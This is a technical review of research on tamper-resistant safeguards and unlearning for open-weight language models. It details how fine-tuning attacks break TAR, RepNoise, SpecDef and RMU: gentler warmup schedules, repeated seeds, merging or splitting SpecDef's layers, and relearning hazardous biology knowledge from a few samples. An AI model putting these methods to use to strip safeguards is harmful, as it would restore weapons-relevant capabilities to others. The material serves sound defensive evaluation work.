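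Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of the RepNoise test questions appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it. This overlap could have helped either side, since both the defence and the attack were trained on test questions. They therefore built a new attack set of 4,986 examples and a test set of 699 questions, with no overlap between training, attack and test data. The models with and without RepNoise again ended up about equally harmful.

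### A gentler start

The third TAR attack in the table raises the learning rate over 30 warmup steps and then holds it constant. In TAR's own code, its results varied widely between seeds, and it sometimes failed. Qi and colleagues changed only the schedule, to 100 warmup steps followed by cosine decay. The attack then succeeded every time, and running it with the Hugging Face trainer improved it further. The new schedule used no extra data, and they estimate that each version takes about $8.8 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations.

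They got the idea for the new schedule from the failed attacks. In those runs, the loss shot up during the first few steps, when the gradients were extremely large. They suspected that these gradients caused large, unintended changes to the weights, damaging the model too badly for the rest of the run to repair. If so, an attacker who starts with much smaller steps should succeed. With 100 warmup steps, the spike largely disappeared and the loss fell smoothly to near zero.

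A model with a single weight shows why the size of the first steps can decide the outcome. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2} L w^2$, where $L$ is the curvature, a measure of how sharply the loss bends. The gradient is $Lw$, so a step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$w \leftarrow (1 - \eta L)\, w$$

The weight moves towards the minimum at zero if $\eta L$ is below 2 and away from it if $\eta L$ is above 2. Suppose the curvature $L$ is 200,000. At a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, $\eta L$ is 4, so each step triples the distance from the minimum, and after ten steps the weight is about 59,000 times further away than when it began. At a tenth of that learning rate, $\eta L$ is 0.4 and each step removes 40% of the distance. With 100 warmup steps, the attacker's learning rate stays at or below this lower value for the first ten steps, but with 30 it exceeds that value after three.

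This explanation fits TAR only if the region of high curvature is small enough that the model leaves it before the learning rate gets high. The smooth fall in the loss is consistent with that. AdamW complicates the explanation because it divides each gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a huge gradient doesn't produce a proportionally huge step. But even a step of normal size can overshoot where the curvature is high.

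The new schedule changed both the warmup and the later decay, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The warmup is much more likely to be the cause. Under a standard cosine schedule, the learning rate is still about 97% of its peak 100 steps after warmup ends, so the decay can have had very little effect by the time the spike would have occurred. The explanation has decent support, since Qi and colleagues used it to predict which change would break the defence. It applies only to TAR, and they did not trace RepNoise's failures to anything similar.

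### What a failed attack measures

Suppose a tester attacks a model by fine-tuning it on biology papers and it still scores 27%. The model may lack the knowledge and have been unable to learn it from those papers. Or the training run may have gone wrong, in which case the score is weak evidence of what the model knows or could learn. Changing the seed or the schedule helps to distinguish these cases because it gives the model no new information. If accuracy then rises from 27% to over 60% with the same papers and number of steps, the first run failed because of poor optimisation.

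This result doesn't show that the knowledge was in the weights all along, because the forget set consists of biology text and a model that had never seen the subject might have learned some of it during the attack. Training on data that leaves out the missing topic is a more direct test, and both defences also did badly on it.

An attacker can fix a failure of optimisation much more easily than a lack of knowledge. A spike in the loss shows up on any plot of the training run, and a longer warmup is one of the first things a practitioner would try. TAR was meant to keep a model ignorant under attack, but in at least some of the runs its developers reported as successes, it had only made the model hard to train.

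### How many tries an attacker needs

If one run of an attack succeeds with probability $p$, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ runs succeeds is

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each run of the attack independently has probability $p = 0.3$ of breaking the defence, a tester who runs it once will see the defence hold 70% of the time, but an attacker can run it five times and succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$.

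| Chance that one run succeeds | 5 runs | 20 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 59 |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 29 |
| 30% | 83% | 99.9% | 9 |

It is reasonable to assume that runs are independent when only the seed changes. The attacker must also recognise a successful run, but WMDP is public, so that takes one more test per run. A real attacker would change the settings after a few failures, which should work better than trying new seeds with the same settings.

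The formula also limits what a tester can conclude from failed attacks. An attack with a true success rate of 45% would still fail five times in a row about 5% of the time, so five failures rule out only success rates above roughly 45%, at the usual 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 5% takes 59 failures and no successes. Five seeds were plenty for Qi and colleagues to show that the attacks could work, but a developer would need many more to show that an attack doesn't work.

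If each run succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker needs $1/p$ runs on average, so a defence that makes 70% of runs fail raises the expected number of runs from 1 to about 3.3. For TAR, one run of $8.8 \times 10^{17}$ operations would take about 37 minutes on a single GPU that performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second, an assumed but realistic speed for the hardware that Qi and colleagues used. Their operation counts are accurate only to an order of magnitude, but even if the true figure is several times higher, an attacker could still make dozens of attempts.

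### Three epochs on six defences

Qi and colleagues examined two defences and kept their budgets within what the developers had tested. In May 2026, Zloczower and colleagues examined how a wider range of defences holds up when the attacker simply keeps fine-tuning. They borrowed the idea from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a classifier. Researchers in that field plot an attack's success against the number of iterations and check that doubling the iterations doesn't help. If it does, the attack was too weak to support a claim about the defence.

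They applied each of six defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to four models (Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β). They then attacked each defended model by training it with LoRA on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs for three epochs (3,375 steps at eight examples per step). They ran each attack at peak learning rates of $10^{-5}$, $3 \times 10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$, for a total of $6 \times 4 \times 3 = 72$ defended runs. They also attacked the four undefended models in the same way at each learning rate, which added 12 runs.

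In each run they saved 21 checkpoints at increasing intervals. At every checkpoint the model answered 1,000 harmful prompts that the attack had not used, and a StrongREJECT grader scored the answers from 0 to 1. They measured general ability as the model's average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests, with 600 questions in all.

In all 72 defended runs, harmfulness was higher at the end than at release. The average rise was 0.372, with individual rises ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 after three epochs, practically the same as the undefended model's 0.528.

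The rise in harmfulness in all 72 cases is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of these models start close to zero, so almost any change counts as a rise. The smallest rise is too small to matter. The average and the Llama-3.1 figures are better evidence. It is also unclear whether the extra epochs caused most of the increase. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so many of these defences didn't delay the attacker much.

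Some of the attacked models became harmful and lost ability at the same time, which is what a self-destructing defence is supposed to achieve. The effect was mild for CTRAP on Zephyr. At the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while general ability fell from 0.574 to 0.501, and an attacker would probably accept that loss. VAA on Qwen3 lost more ability, dropping from 0.455 to 0.255, about the score from guessing on four-option questions. Its harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and fell back to 0.241. Whether the attack on VAA counts as a success depends on the utility floor. In other runs, such as Vaccine on Llama-2, the attack raised both harmfulness (from 0.013 to 0.393) and ability (from 0.451 to 0.537).

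The one clear exception was VAA on Zephyr, where harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any checkpoint or learning rate. But the defense also lowered the model's ability score, which was 0.425 before the attack, compared with 0.664 for the ordinary Zephyr, and 0.378 after the strongest attack. VAA did much less well on the other models, and Zloczower and colleagues don't claim to know whether it would hold on Zephyr under a longer attack.

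Every run used one seed, which is a real weakness given what happened with RepNoise and TAR. It doesn't threaten the general finding, because chance is unlikely to have raised harmfulness in so many runs on four models. It matters more for the exception, VAA on Zephyr, where three runs, each at a different learning rate, provide little evidence of what an attacker could achieve with fifty tries.

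The experiment had other limits. It used only one attack dataset, and the later epochs repeated the same 9,000 examples, so it tested longer training but not more data. Zloczower and colleagues also built the six defended models themselves, and a developer's own version of any of them might do better. For SAM-unlearning, they had to adapt a method designed to remove biology knowledge so that it would suppress harmful answers. The early checkpoints are hard to interpret because the learning rate was warming up until step 337. At step 33 it had reached only about a tenth of its peak, so low harmfulness at that point partly reflects the low learning rate.

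### What the defenders can still claim

Qi and colleagues consulted the developers of both methods to confirm that the new implementations were correct. TAR's developers also found that the data meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities had contained many biology texts, which worked against the removal of biology knowledge. They took those texts out and released a second version of the model, which Qi and colleagues used for their main results at the developers' request. The failures with new seeds and schedules therefore occurred in the corrected model. The correction did fix a separate weakness to a change of prompt format.

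The 1,000-step attacks were well within TAR's original claim but exceed the smaller claim in the revised paper. The revised version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) gives 500 steps as an example of a reasonable limit on the attacker.

Later results suggest that even the smaller claim is too strong. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (February 2026) attacked ten earlier defences, including TAR and RepNoise, at several learning rates with three seeds each. Rosati had also led the work on RepNoise, so he was in part testing his own method. They counted the steps until the model scored over 60% on WMDP's biology questions. All the models derive from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is slightly newer than the model TAR's developers used.

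| Learning rate | Undefended | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 93 steps | 46.8% after 510 steps | 30.7% after 510 steps |
| $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 30 | 40 | 126 |
| $8 \times 10^{-6}$ | 20 | 30 | 76 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 20 | 30 | 66 |
| $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 10 | 33 | 66 |

Testing only at the lowest rate would have made TAR look excellent. At each of the other four rates, the attack reached 60% in 126 steps or fewer, well within the 500-step budget.

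The same table also provides the best evidence that TAR has some effect. At the four higher rates, the attacker needed roughly three to seven times as many steps against TAR as against the undefended model. Some of that gap arises because the undefended model began at 48.2% in this test and TAR at 29.0%, so the attacker had more accuracy to recover with TAR. Qi and colleagues also acknowledge that, when they used the TAR developers' code, the defence made it harder to recover accuracy with two of the three original configurations, and that an attacker who stopped after one unlucky run would have failed.

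Qi and colleagues accept that defences of this kind may make attacks harder and could have some value for that reason. The gain looks small against deliberate attackers, because once one finds the right warmup, others can copy it. Rosati and colleagues also found that, at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the number of steps an attacker needs rose only from twenty to sixty-six, and both are trivial amounts of training.

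### Can a developer guarantee slow training?

All of these results are empirical, but if a defence works by slowing training, a developer might hope to prove how slow training becomes. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, an earlier workshop paper by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, proposed to lock a model by making training too slow and unstable to succeed on any later task. The 2026 paper develops the theory and then proves a limit on it.

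The theory begins with the curvature in the one-weight example. For many weights, $L$ is a bound on how quickly the gradient can change, and it is at least as large as the greatest curvature in any direction. For a convex loss (one shaped like a bowl), the best standard method that uses only gradients comes within $\epsilon$ of the lowest loss after a number of steps

$$k \approx \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert \theta_0 - \theta_* \rVert^2}{\epsilon}}$$

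where $\theta_0$ is the released weights and $\theta_*$ the weights the attacker wants. A hundredfold increase in $L$ therefore means ten times as many steps. The losses of real language models are not convex, but high curvature still forces the attacker to use a small learning rate.

Rosati and colleagues consider what a defender could change. One option is to place the model in a bad local minimum, a hollow in the loss from which gradient descent can't escape. Such hollows are rare in large networks and hard to find, and an attacker can get out of them by adding noise to the updates. The defender could also try to put the released weights far from $\theta_*$, but a pretrained model is already close to good weights for most tasks, and earlier attempts to increase the distance did not work. That leaves the curvature, and they prove that the curvature is tied to the singular values of the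 weight matrices. (The largest singular value of a matrix is the most by which it can stretch a vector.)

Their method, SpecDef, raises the curvature without changing what the model computes. It picks a few layers, multiplies their largest singular values by a factor $\alpha$, and inserts an extra layer after each one to undo the scaling. For example, suppose a model computes $y = 2x$, and the developer replaces the 2 with two weights in sequence, $w_1 = 20{,}000$ and $w_2 = 0.0001$. The output is still $2x$, but a small change in $w_2$ now changes the output 20,000 times as much as the same change in the original weight did. For a squared-error loss, the curvature with respect to $w_2$ is therefore $w_1^2 = 4 \times 10^8$ times as large. An attacker using plain gradient descent has to cut the learning rate by about the same factor to keep training from diverging.

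In the experiments, the defence worked against ordinary attacks. With $\alpha = 10{,}000$ on five randomly chosen layers of an unlearned Llama-3.1 model, every run diverged at all five learning rates, usually within ten steps. Benchmark scores before the attack hardly changed at any multiplier tested. Sophia, Muon and AdaHessian, three optimisers that try to take curvature into account, did not overcome the defence once $\alpha$ was high enough. In some settings, smaller multipliers made the gradients larger without making training diverge, and the attack became faster than on the undefended model.

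A model locked in this way resists all fine-tuning, including the harmless kind. A hospital that wants to adapt the model to its discharge letters is blocked along with the attacker, which removes one of the main reasons to release weights. Rosati and colleagues chose to study this general form of control and left more selective versions for later.

The lock also fails against anyone who knows how it works. In the one-weight example, the attacker multiplies 20,000 by 0.0001, gets 2, and trains the original model. Rosati and colleagues say openly that an attacker can merge SpecDef's extra layers in the same way. They mention that a developer might disguise the layers, but did not pursue this because they could prove that a more general attack exists. If $M$ is the largest singular value in any of the $n$ layers, an attacker who inserts at most $(k-1)n$ further linear layers can bring it down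 to

$$M^{1/k}$$

The attacker splits each layer into $k$ layers that share the stretching. If the developer has raised a layer's largest singular value to 10,000, splitting it in two gives layers with a largest singular value of 100, and splitting it in four gives layers with a largest singular value of 10. The developer can make the increase as large as they like, but the attacker can undo it with a model that grows in proportion to $k$.

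They also prove that, under fairly standard assumptions about the network and its data, the weight matrices are the only place where a developer can raise the curvature without limit while preserving the model's outputs. From this they conclude that the attack applies to any method that protects open weights by maximising training time. That conclusion is broader than the theorem, because TAR and RepNoise change the model's outputs and the proof covers only changes that preserve them. The gradient spike in TAR makes it plausible that curvature accounts for some of these methods' resistance, but nobody has shown that it accounts for all of it.

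Rosati and colleagues can offer developers a near-guarantee against careless fine-tuning, but they recommend looking for methods that don't depend on slow training to stop deliberate attackers. Their result limits how long a developer can delay an attacker who already has suitable data. It doesn't address how hard that data is to get.

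## Measuring what an attack has recovered

After an attack, a tester has to summarize what the model can do as a score, such as 60% on WMDP's biology questions or 0.52 on StrongREJECT. The score can understate or overstate what the attack recovered. A model that scores 25% on WMDP may not know the subject, but it may also know the answers and not give them in the form the test expects, or be too damaged to answer anything. Conversely, a model can get a high harmfulness score even when it is too damaged to help anyone.

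### Reading a letter from four probabilities

In the standard WMDP test, the model doesn't write an answer. The prompt gives the question and four options labelled A to D, and stops where the letter should come. The tester compares the probabilities that the model gives to the four letters as the next token and records the likeliest:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a \in \{A, B, C, D\}} \pi_\theta(a \mid \text{question, options})$$

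Accuracy is the share of questions for which $\hat{a}$ is the right letter. The method is fast, needs no grader, and works on base models not trained for conversation.

Only the order of the four letters' probabilities matters, however small they are. Suppose a model gives the word "The" a probability of 90%, and the letters A, B, C and D get 0.4%, 0.3%, 0.2% and 0.1%. The tester records A, although the model might have gone on to write "The correct answer is C". A model that can no longer write a coherent paragraph may also still rank the four letters correctly.

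WMDP has 1,273 biology questions, so a model that guesses at random will usually score between 22.6% and 27.4%, and differences within that range can't be distinguished from chance. A score far below the range would be suspicious, for the same reason as in MLAC's yes-or-no task.

A model that knows no biology can also beat random guessing. EleutherAI found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. The unfiltered model in its filtering experiments reached only about 50%, the level at which EleutherAI stopped training it, so choosing the longest option closes most of the gap between random guessing and that model's score.

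### Cloze scoring and the robust subset

To measure knowledge rather than test-taking skill, EleutherAI made two reduced versions of the biology test. One, the robust multiple-choice subset, keeps the letter scoring but drops every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone. That leaves 868 questions, about two thirds of the original.

The cloze version, with 1,076 questions, changes the scoring. The model sees the question without the options, and the tester measures how likely it finds the full text of each answer. For a question $q$ and an answer $a$ of $|a|$ tokens, the usual measure is the perplexity:

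$$\text{PPL}(a \mid q) = \exp\left( -\frac{1}{|a|} \sum_{t=1}^{|a|} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) \right)$$

The answer with the lowest perplexity counts as the model's choice. Dividing by $|a|$ corrects for length, because each extra token lowers an answer's total probability. For example, a two-token answer with token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 has a total probability of 0.05, while a four-token answer with 0.3 for each token has 0.008. Their perplexities are 4.5 and 3.3, so the longer answer counts as the model's choice. EleutherAI had to leave out questions that make sense only with the options in view, such as those with "all of the above".

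Cloze scoring is harder for the model because it can't eliminate bad options. But it tests only one wording of each answer. A model that has learned a fact but would phrase it differently may assign the official answer a low probability, so a low cloze score can also underestimate the model's knowledge.

| Scoring | What the model sees | What the tester reads | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard multiple choice | Question and options | Likeliest letter | Rewards guessing from the options |
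| Robust multiple choice | The same, without the questions that were easiest to guess | Likeliest letter | Other shortcuts may remain |
| Cloze | Question only | Likeliest full answer | Depends on the wording |
| Free text | Question and options | The answer the model writes | Needs a reliable reader |

The two reduced tests can give different results for the same attack. In one experiment, EleutherAI used 32 held-out questions to tune changes to its filtered models' activations at five layers, then applied those changes while the models answered. The attack worked surprisingly well on the robust multiple-choice test but failed on the cloze test. EleutherAI suspects that the models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice questions. This is plausible because 32 questions contain very little biology, and an attack that released stored knowledge should also have raised the cloze score.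 If so, models can still improve their scores on the robust subset through test-taking skill.

### TAR in the chat format

Users normally talk to a chat model through a template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The standard WMDP prompt omits the template. Qi and colleagues put WMDP's biology questions into Llama 3's template and gave them to TAR's first public checkpoint without fine-tuning it.

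The model now mostly wrote free text that didn't begin with an answer letter, so its most likely first letter was no longer a fair measure. GPT-4o and human readers therefore separately worked out which option each answer chose. Accuracy was above 45% whether GPT-4o or humans read the answers, compared with about 25% on the standard test. Checking with humans was sensible because GPT-4o knows a lot of biology and might read the right option into a vague answer.

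So the standard test understated what the first checkpoint could do, and an attacker could exploit this without any training. Qi and colleagues conclude that the model had kept more of the hazardous knowledge than the original evaluation suggested. They are probably right, but the 45% is weaker evidence than it looks, because always choosing the longest option scores about the same. Some of the rise could come from the model regaining its ability to take multiple-choice tests. Running the chat format on the robust subset would help to separate that ability from hazardous knowledge.

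TAR's corrected second checkpoint showed no such rise. Qi and colleagues recommend trying a few reasonable templates in any evaluation, though they accept that nobody can try them all.

### What else TAR damaged

The second checkpoint's steady score would be good news if the model otherwise worked normally. Qi and colleagues tested both checkpoints on a wider range of tasks than TAR's developers had used:

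| Test | Undefended | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge, multiple choice) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| GPT-2 perplexity on harmless biology answers (lower is more fluent) | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |
| SORRY-Bench (share of harmful requests fulfilled) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |

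The TAR models lost about ten points on MMLU, which is serious but might be tolerable. Their performance on GSM8K collapsed. A model has to write out its solution to a GSM8K problem, and the TAR models often wrote nonsense. MMLU only requires choosing among four options, which probably explains why the MMLU score reflected so little of the damage.

Hossain and colleagues found a similar problem when they had the TAR model write its answers to MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. It scored 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. The automatic parser marked 22% of the TAR model's responses wrong because they gave no letter, usually copying an option's text instead. When a language model graded the full responses, the score rose to 24%, so the answer format explains about six points of the gap. Most of the rest is real damage to the model.

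For the perplexity row, Qi and colleagues asked the models 100 harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and measured how well GPT-2, an older language model, could predict the answers. The rise from 3.8 to 16.4 means the second checkpoint's text was much less fluent. Perplexity doesn't measure whether an answer is correct, and repetitive text can have low perplexity, but the researchers also read the responses and found that some were garbled.

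The second checkpoint may thus have stayed near 25% in the chat format because it kept less hazardous knowledge than the first, because it became bad at answering biology questions of any kind, or both. A WMDP score can't distinguish these explanations.

The last row of the table shows that the first checkpoint also became more willing to comply with harmful requests. It fulfilled 58.3% of those in SORRY-Bench, more than two and a half times the undefended model's rate. Qi and colleagues tried two prompt formats and reported whichever gave the lower figure, so the comparison favours TAR if anything. They suggest that training the model to lose biology knowledge also made it forget some of its refusal training. A developer who tested only on WMDP would have missed the increase in harmful compliance.

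### Why an attack needs a utility floor

Damage to the model can also make an attack look more successful than it is. Hossain and colleagues searched for the training settings that gave the attacked model the highest StrongREJECT score. When they put no limit on the damage, the top-scoring model from full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would give 10%. StrongREJECT rates how specific and convincing an answer is but doesn't check whether it is correct, so a search that maximises this score can select a model that writes detailed, confident but wrong instructions.

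This is the reason for a utility floor. If an attacked model may lose at most 10% of its original score, Qwen3-8B must still score at least 53% on MMLU-Pro after the attack, which rules out the damaged model. Some attackers might accept a worse model.

Requiring a minimum score on a single test can still miss damage to other abilities. Hossain and colleagues support using MMLU-Pro alone by reporting that when MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores on tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. A fall on MMLU-Pro is therefore a good warning sign, but this doesn't show that the other abilities are intact when the MMLU-Pro score holds up, and TAR's results on MMLU and GSM8K give reason to doubt that they are.

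The score used to set the floor also matters. Hossain and colleagues measure the loss from each model's own score before the attack. The TAR model starts at 18%, so a 10% relative loss puts its floor at about 16%. An attacked model can meet this floor and still be nearly useless, and the floor doesn't penalise the defence for causing that damage. A tester therefore also needs to compare the defended model with the original.

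A low harmfulness score can also come from a model's weakness. After malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 on StrongREJECT and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84. The two models refused at almost the same rate (12% and 10%), so the smaller one scored lower mostly because it wrote worse answers. Reporting refusals separately from answer quality makes this visible, and it can also show that a defence had some effect. After the same kinds of attack, the TAR model still refused 38% of requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model, so its lower harmfulness was not only a result of collapse.

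### TRIAGE: resistance or collapse?

Collapse is especially easy to mistake for a successful defence in tests of unlearning. A collapsed model scores about 25% on WMDP before the attack and, if a short fine-tuning run can't repair it, about 25% afterwards, the same scores that a successful defence would give.

In September 2026, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, proposed a way to tell such cases apart by examining the weights. Their main measure, Concept Fisher or CoFi, records how sensitive the model's loss on a collection of texts $C$ is to each weight $\theta_i$:

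$$\hat{F}_i(C; \theta) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{x \in C} \left( \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x; \theta)}{\partial \theta_i} \right)^2$$

They compute this for the original weights $\theta$ and the unlearned weights $\theta'$, and report the relative change:

$$\Delta\text{CoFi}(C) = \frac{\lVert \hat{F}(C; \theta) - \hat{F}(C; \theta') \rVert}{\lVert \hat{F}(C; \theta) \rVert} \times 100\%$$

The change in the model's behavior is measured on three collections of text: the forget set, texts from the same field that the model should still handle, and general text from Wikipedia. Well-targeted unlearning should change behavior much more on the forget set than on the other two. A large change on the general text suggests that the method has damaged the whole model.

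Ataee and Triantafillou applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B, then fine-tuned eleven of the resulting models with a fixed budget to see how much accuracy returned on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions.

| Models | Change on forget set | Change on general text | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that hardly changed | At most 0.08% | 0.2% to 0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
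| Five that changed but still worked | 6.1% to 7.6% | 0.2% to 2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Three that collapsed | 2.8% to 14.2% | 11.4% to 15.3% | 0 to 1.2 points |

The last column alone is misleading about which models are most durable. The three models that hardly changed had nothing to regain. The collapsed models include one made by gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the forget set badly. Its accuracy on the hazardous questions fell by 55% of its original value, almost the same as the 54% for Adaptive-RMU, a variant of the method that Li and colleagues proposed alongside WMDP. The attack then restored 30.2 points to Adaptive-RMU and at most 1.2 to the gradient-ascent model. But the gradient-ascent model's perplexity on ordinary text had risen roughly a thousandfold, so its small recovery is not good evidence of resistance.

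Across the eleven models, a larger CoFi change on the forget set correlated with more recovery (Spearman's $\rho = 0.65$, $p = 0.030$). If anything, then, a large change inside the model suggests that an attacker can recover some of the knowledge, and it should not be taken as evidence that the knowledge is gone.

With only eleven models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.06 to 0.90 by a standard approximation. Even this wide interval assumes the models are independent, although they share one base model and several of the methods are closely related. Without the three collapsed models, the Spearman correlation is 0.68 but $p$ rises to 0.062. Much of the pattern may come from the difference between models that hardly changed and those that changed more. Among the five that changed and still worked, the CoFi values are close together while recovery varies fivefold,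 so CoFi seems to be little help in predicting which of these would recover most.

Testers also may not need CoFi to detect collapse. Ataee and Triantafillou found that the models with large changes on general text had also lost much of their general accuracy, so an ordinary ability test would have detected the collapse. CoFi estimates can also be noisy. For gradient ascent, the change on general text was 15.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 16.1 points.

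CoFi adds more new information when it disagrees with accuracy, as it often did on texts close to the forget set. These disagreements may reflect hidden damage or changes that don't matter. There is no independent measure of where a model stores its knowledge that could settle the question. Ataee and Triantafillou present TRIAGE as a way to choose which models need further testing.

### From benchmark scores to real ability

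Even an accurate WMDP score doesn't establish whether a model could help with weapons. Li and colleagues warned that a high score doesn't show that it could, and EleutherAI notes that such help may require abilities the questions don't test, such as interpreting images or using software tools. A model that stays at 25% may still be useful to someone who can supply the missing documents in the prompt.

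Accuracy also weights every question equally. In a real project, one missing step can make everything else a person knows useless, so a rise from 27% to 40% could matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on which answers the attack recovered. The TAR, TamperBench and TRIAGE experiments did not measure whether a person could achieve more with an attacked model than without it.

WMDP is more dependable for comparing models under the same attack. If a defended model and an undefended one both reach 65% with similar effort, the defence has not kept the tested facts from the attacker, however useful those facts are in practice. If the defended model stays at 27%, the tester still has to check whether the model works normally on other subjects and whether asking differently would have produced the answers.

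## Testing whether unlearning removed knowledge or only suppressed it

A model that scores low after unlearning may have lost the knowledge, or it may still hold the knowledge in its weights without using it. The difference matters a lot for open-weight models, because a little training can undo suppression. Testers look for suppressed knowledge by fine-tuning the unlearned model and checking whether the knowledge comes back. But fine-tuning can also teach the model new knowledge, so if accuracy rises from 25% to 60%, the model may have had the answers all along or may have learned them during fine-tuning.

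### How RMU makes a model fail

The standard example of unlearning is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), the method that Li and colleagues introduced together with WMDP. The developer picks a layer of the model, draws a random direction $u$ and keeps it fixed. Training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f} \sum_{t \in x} \lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r} \sum_{t \in x} \lVert h_\theta(t) - h_{\theta_0}(t) \rVert^2$$

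where $D_f$ is the forget set, $D_r$ the retain set, $h_\theta(t)$ the layer's activation at token $t$, $h_{\theta_0}(t)$ the same activation in the original model, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. On hazardous text the layer learns to put out the same large, meaningless vector whatever the text says, so the later layers have nothing useful to work with. On other text its output should stay as it was.

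RMU works well when judged by benchmark scores. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested a public RMU version of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model. The RMU version scored 29.9% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 64.4% for the original model, and lost only one point on MMLU.

Nothing in RMU's loss requires the model to erase anything. RMU trains only a small part of the network, so knowledge stored elsewhere should still be there. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pushed the activations towards a direction associated with truthful answers instead of a random one. Zephyr's WMDP accuracy still fell from 54.4% to 28.2%, and its score on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness rose from 39.0% to 44.9%. This fits the view that RMU steers the model away from an answer, though it doesn't prove that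 the answer is still stored.

What would count as removal? Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define it through a thought experiment. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose the year had been 1949, and the model had learned that instead. If unlearning removed the fact, the weights afterwards should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. Formally, with $Y$ the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning method, the mutual information is zero:

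$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from the rest of the training data, and testers cannot calculate it for a real model. The usual substitute is to compare the unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the forget set, but *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls this computationally infeasible for modern language models. Most researchers have therefore relied on relearning attacks, which differ mainly in the data used to fine-tune the unlearned model.

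| The attacker trains on | A rise suggests retained knowledge if | Other possible causes of a rise |
|---|---|---|
| The forget set | Very few examples are enough | The examples contain the answers |
| Related public text | The text leaves out the answers | The model can infer them, or writes better than before |
| Some removed facts, with scoring on others | The facts are independent | The questions share a shortcut |
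| The retain set or unrelated text | The text has nothing to do with the topic | The model regains test-taking skill |

### Training on the forget set

An attacker who fine-tunes on the whole forget set will usually succeed, whether or not unlearning removed anything, so testers look at how quickly the knowledge returns. Łucki and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune three versions of Zephyr on a handful of samples. One had undergone RMU and another NPO (negative preference optimisation), which trains a model to avoid the content of the forget set. They had trained the third with DPO, a common preference-training method, to refuse questions about the hazardous topics.

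| WMDP biology accuracy | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After 5 samples from the forget set | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| After 10 samples from the retain set | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

RMU's 62.4% is only two points below the original model's score. The rise is about 414 more correct answers on 1,273 questions, far more than five samples could contain. The table also shows that the RMU model recovered more than the model that had only learned to refuse, which undercuts the main argument for unlearning, that it protects better than refusals.

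The speed of recovery is generally hard to interpret, though recovery from only five samples is an easy case. Deeb and Roger point out that there is no reliable baseline for how many steps or samples a model without the knowledge would need to learn it. Slow recovery may also mean only that the model is hard to train, as with TAR.

### Training on related public text

The attacker may also fine-tune on text that is close to the topic but leaves out the answers. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, found public articles on the subjects of 15 WMDP questions and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background. They checked that the paragraphs did not directly answer any evaluation question. After fine-tuning on this text, the model answered 70 WMDP questions without seeing the options, and another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The average score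 for a Zephyr model unlearned by gradient ascent rose from 1.27 to 6.2, about the level of the original model.

It is hard to tell how much of this rise reflects recovered knowledge. Gradient ascent can leave a model writing garbled text, and a grader will give higher scores once fine-tuning has repaired the prose, whether or not the facts are right. Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They trained Llama 2 to memorise an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, applied unlearning to the excerpt, and then fine-tuned the model on general facts about the characters. Its completions moved back towards the novel's exact wording, which the model could not have worked out from those facts.

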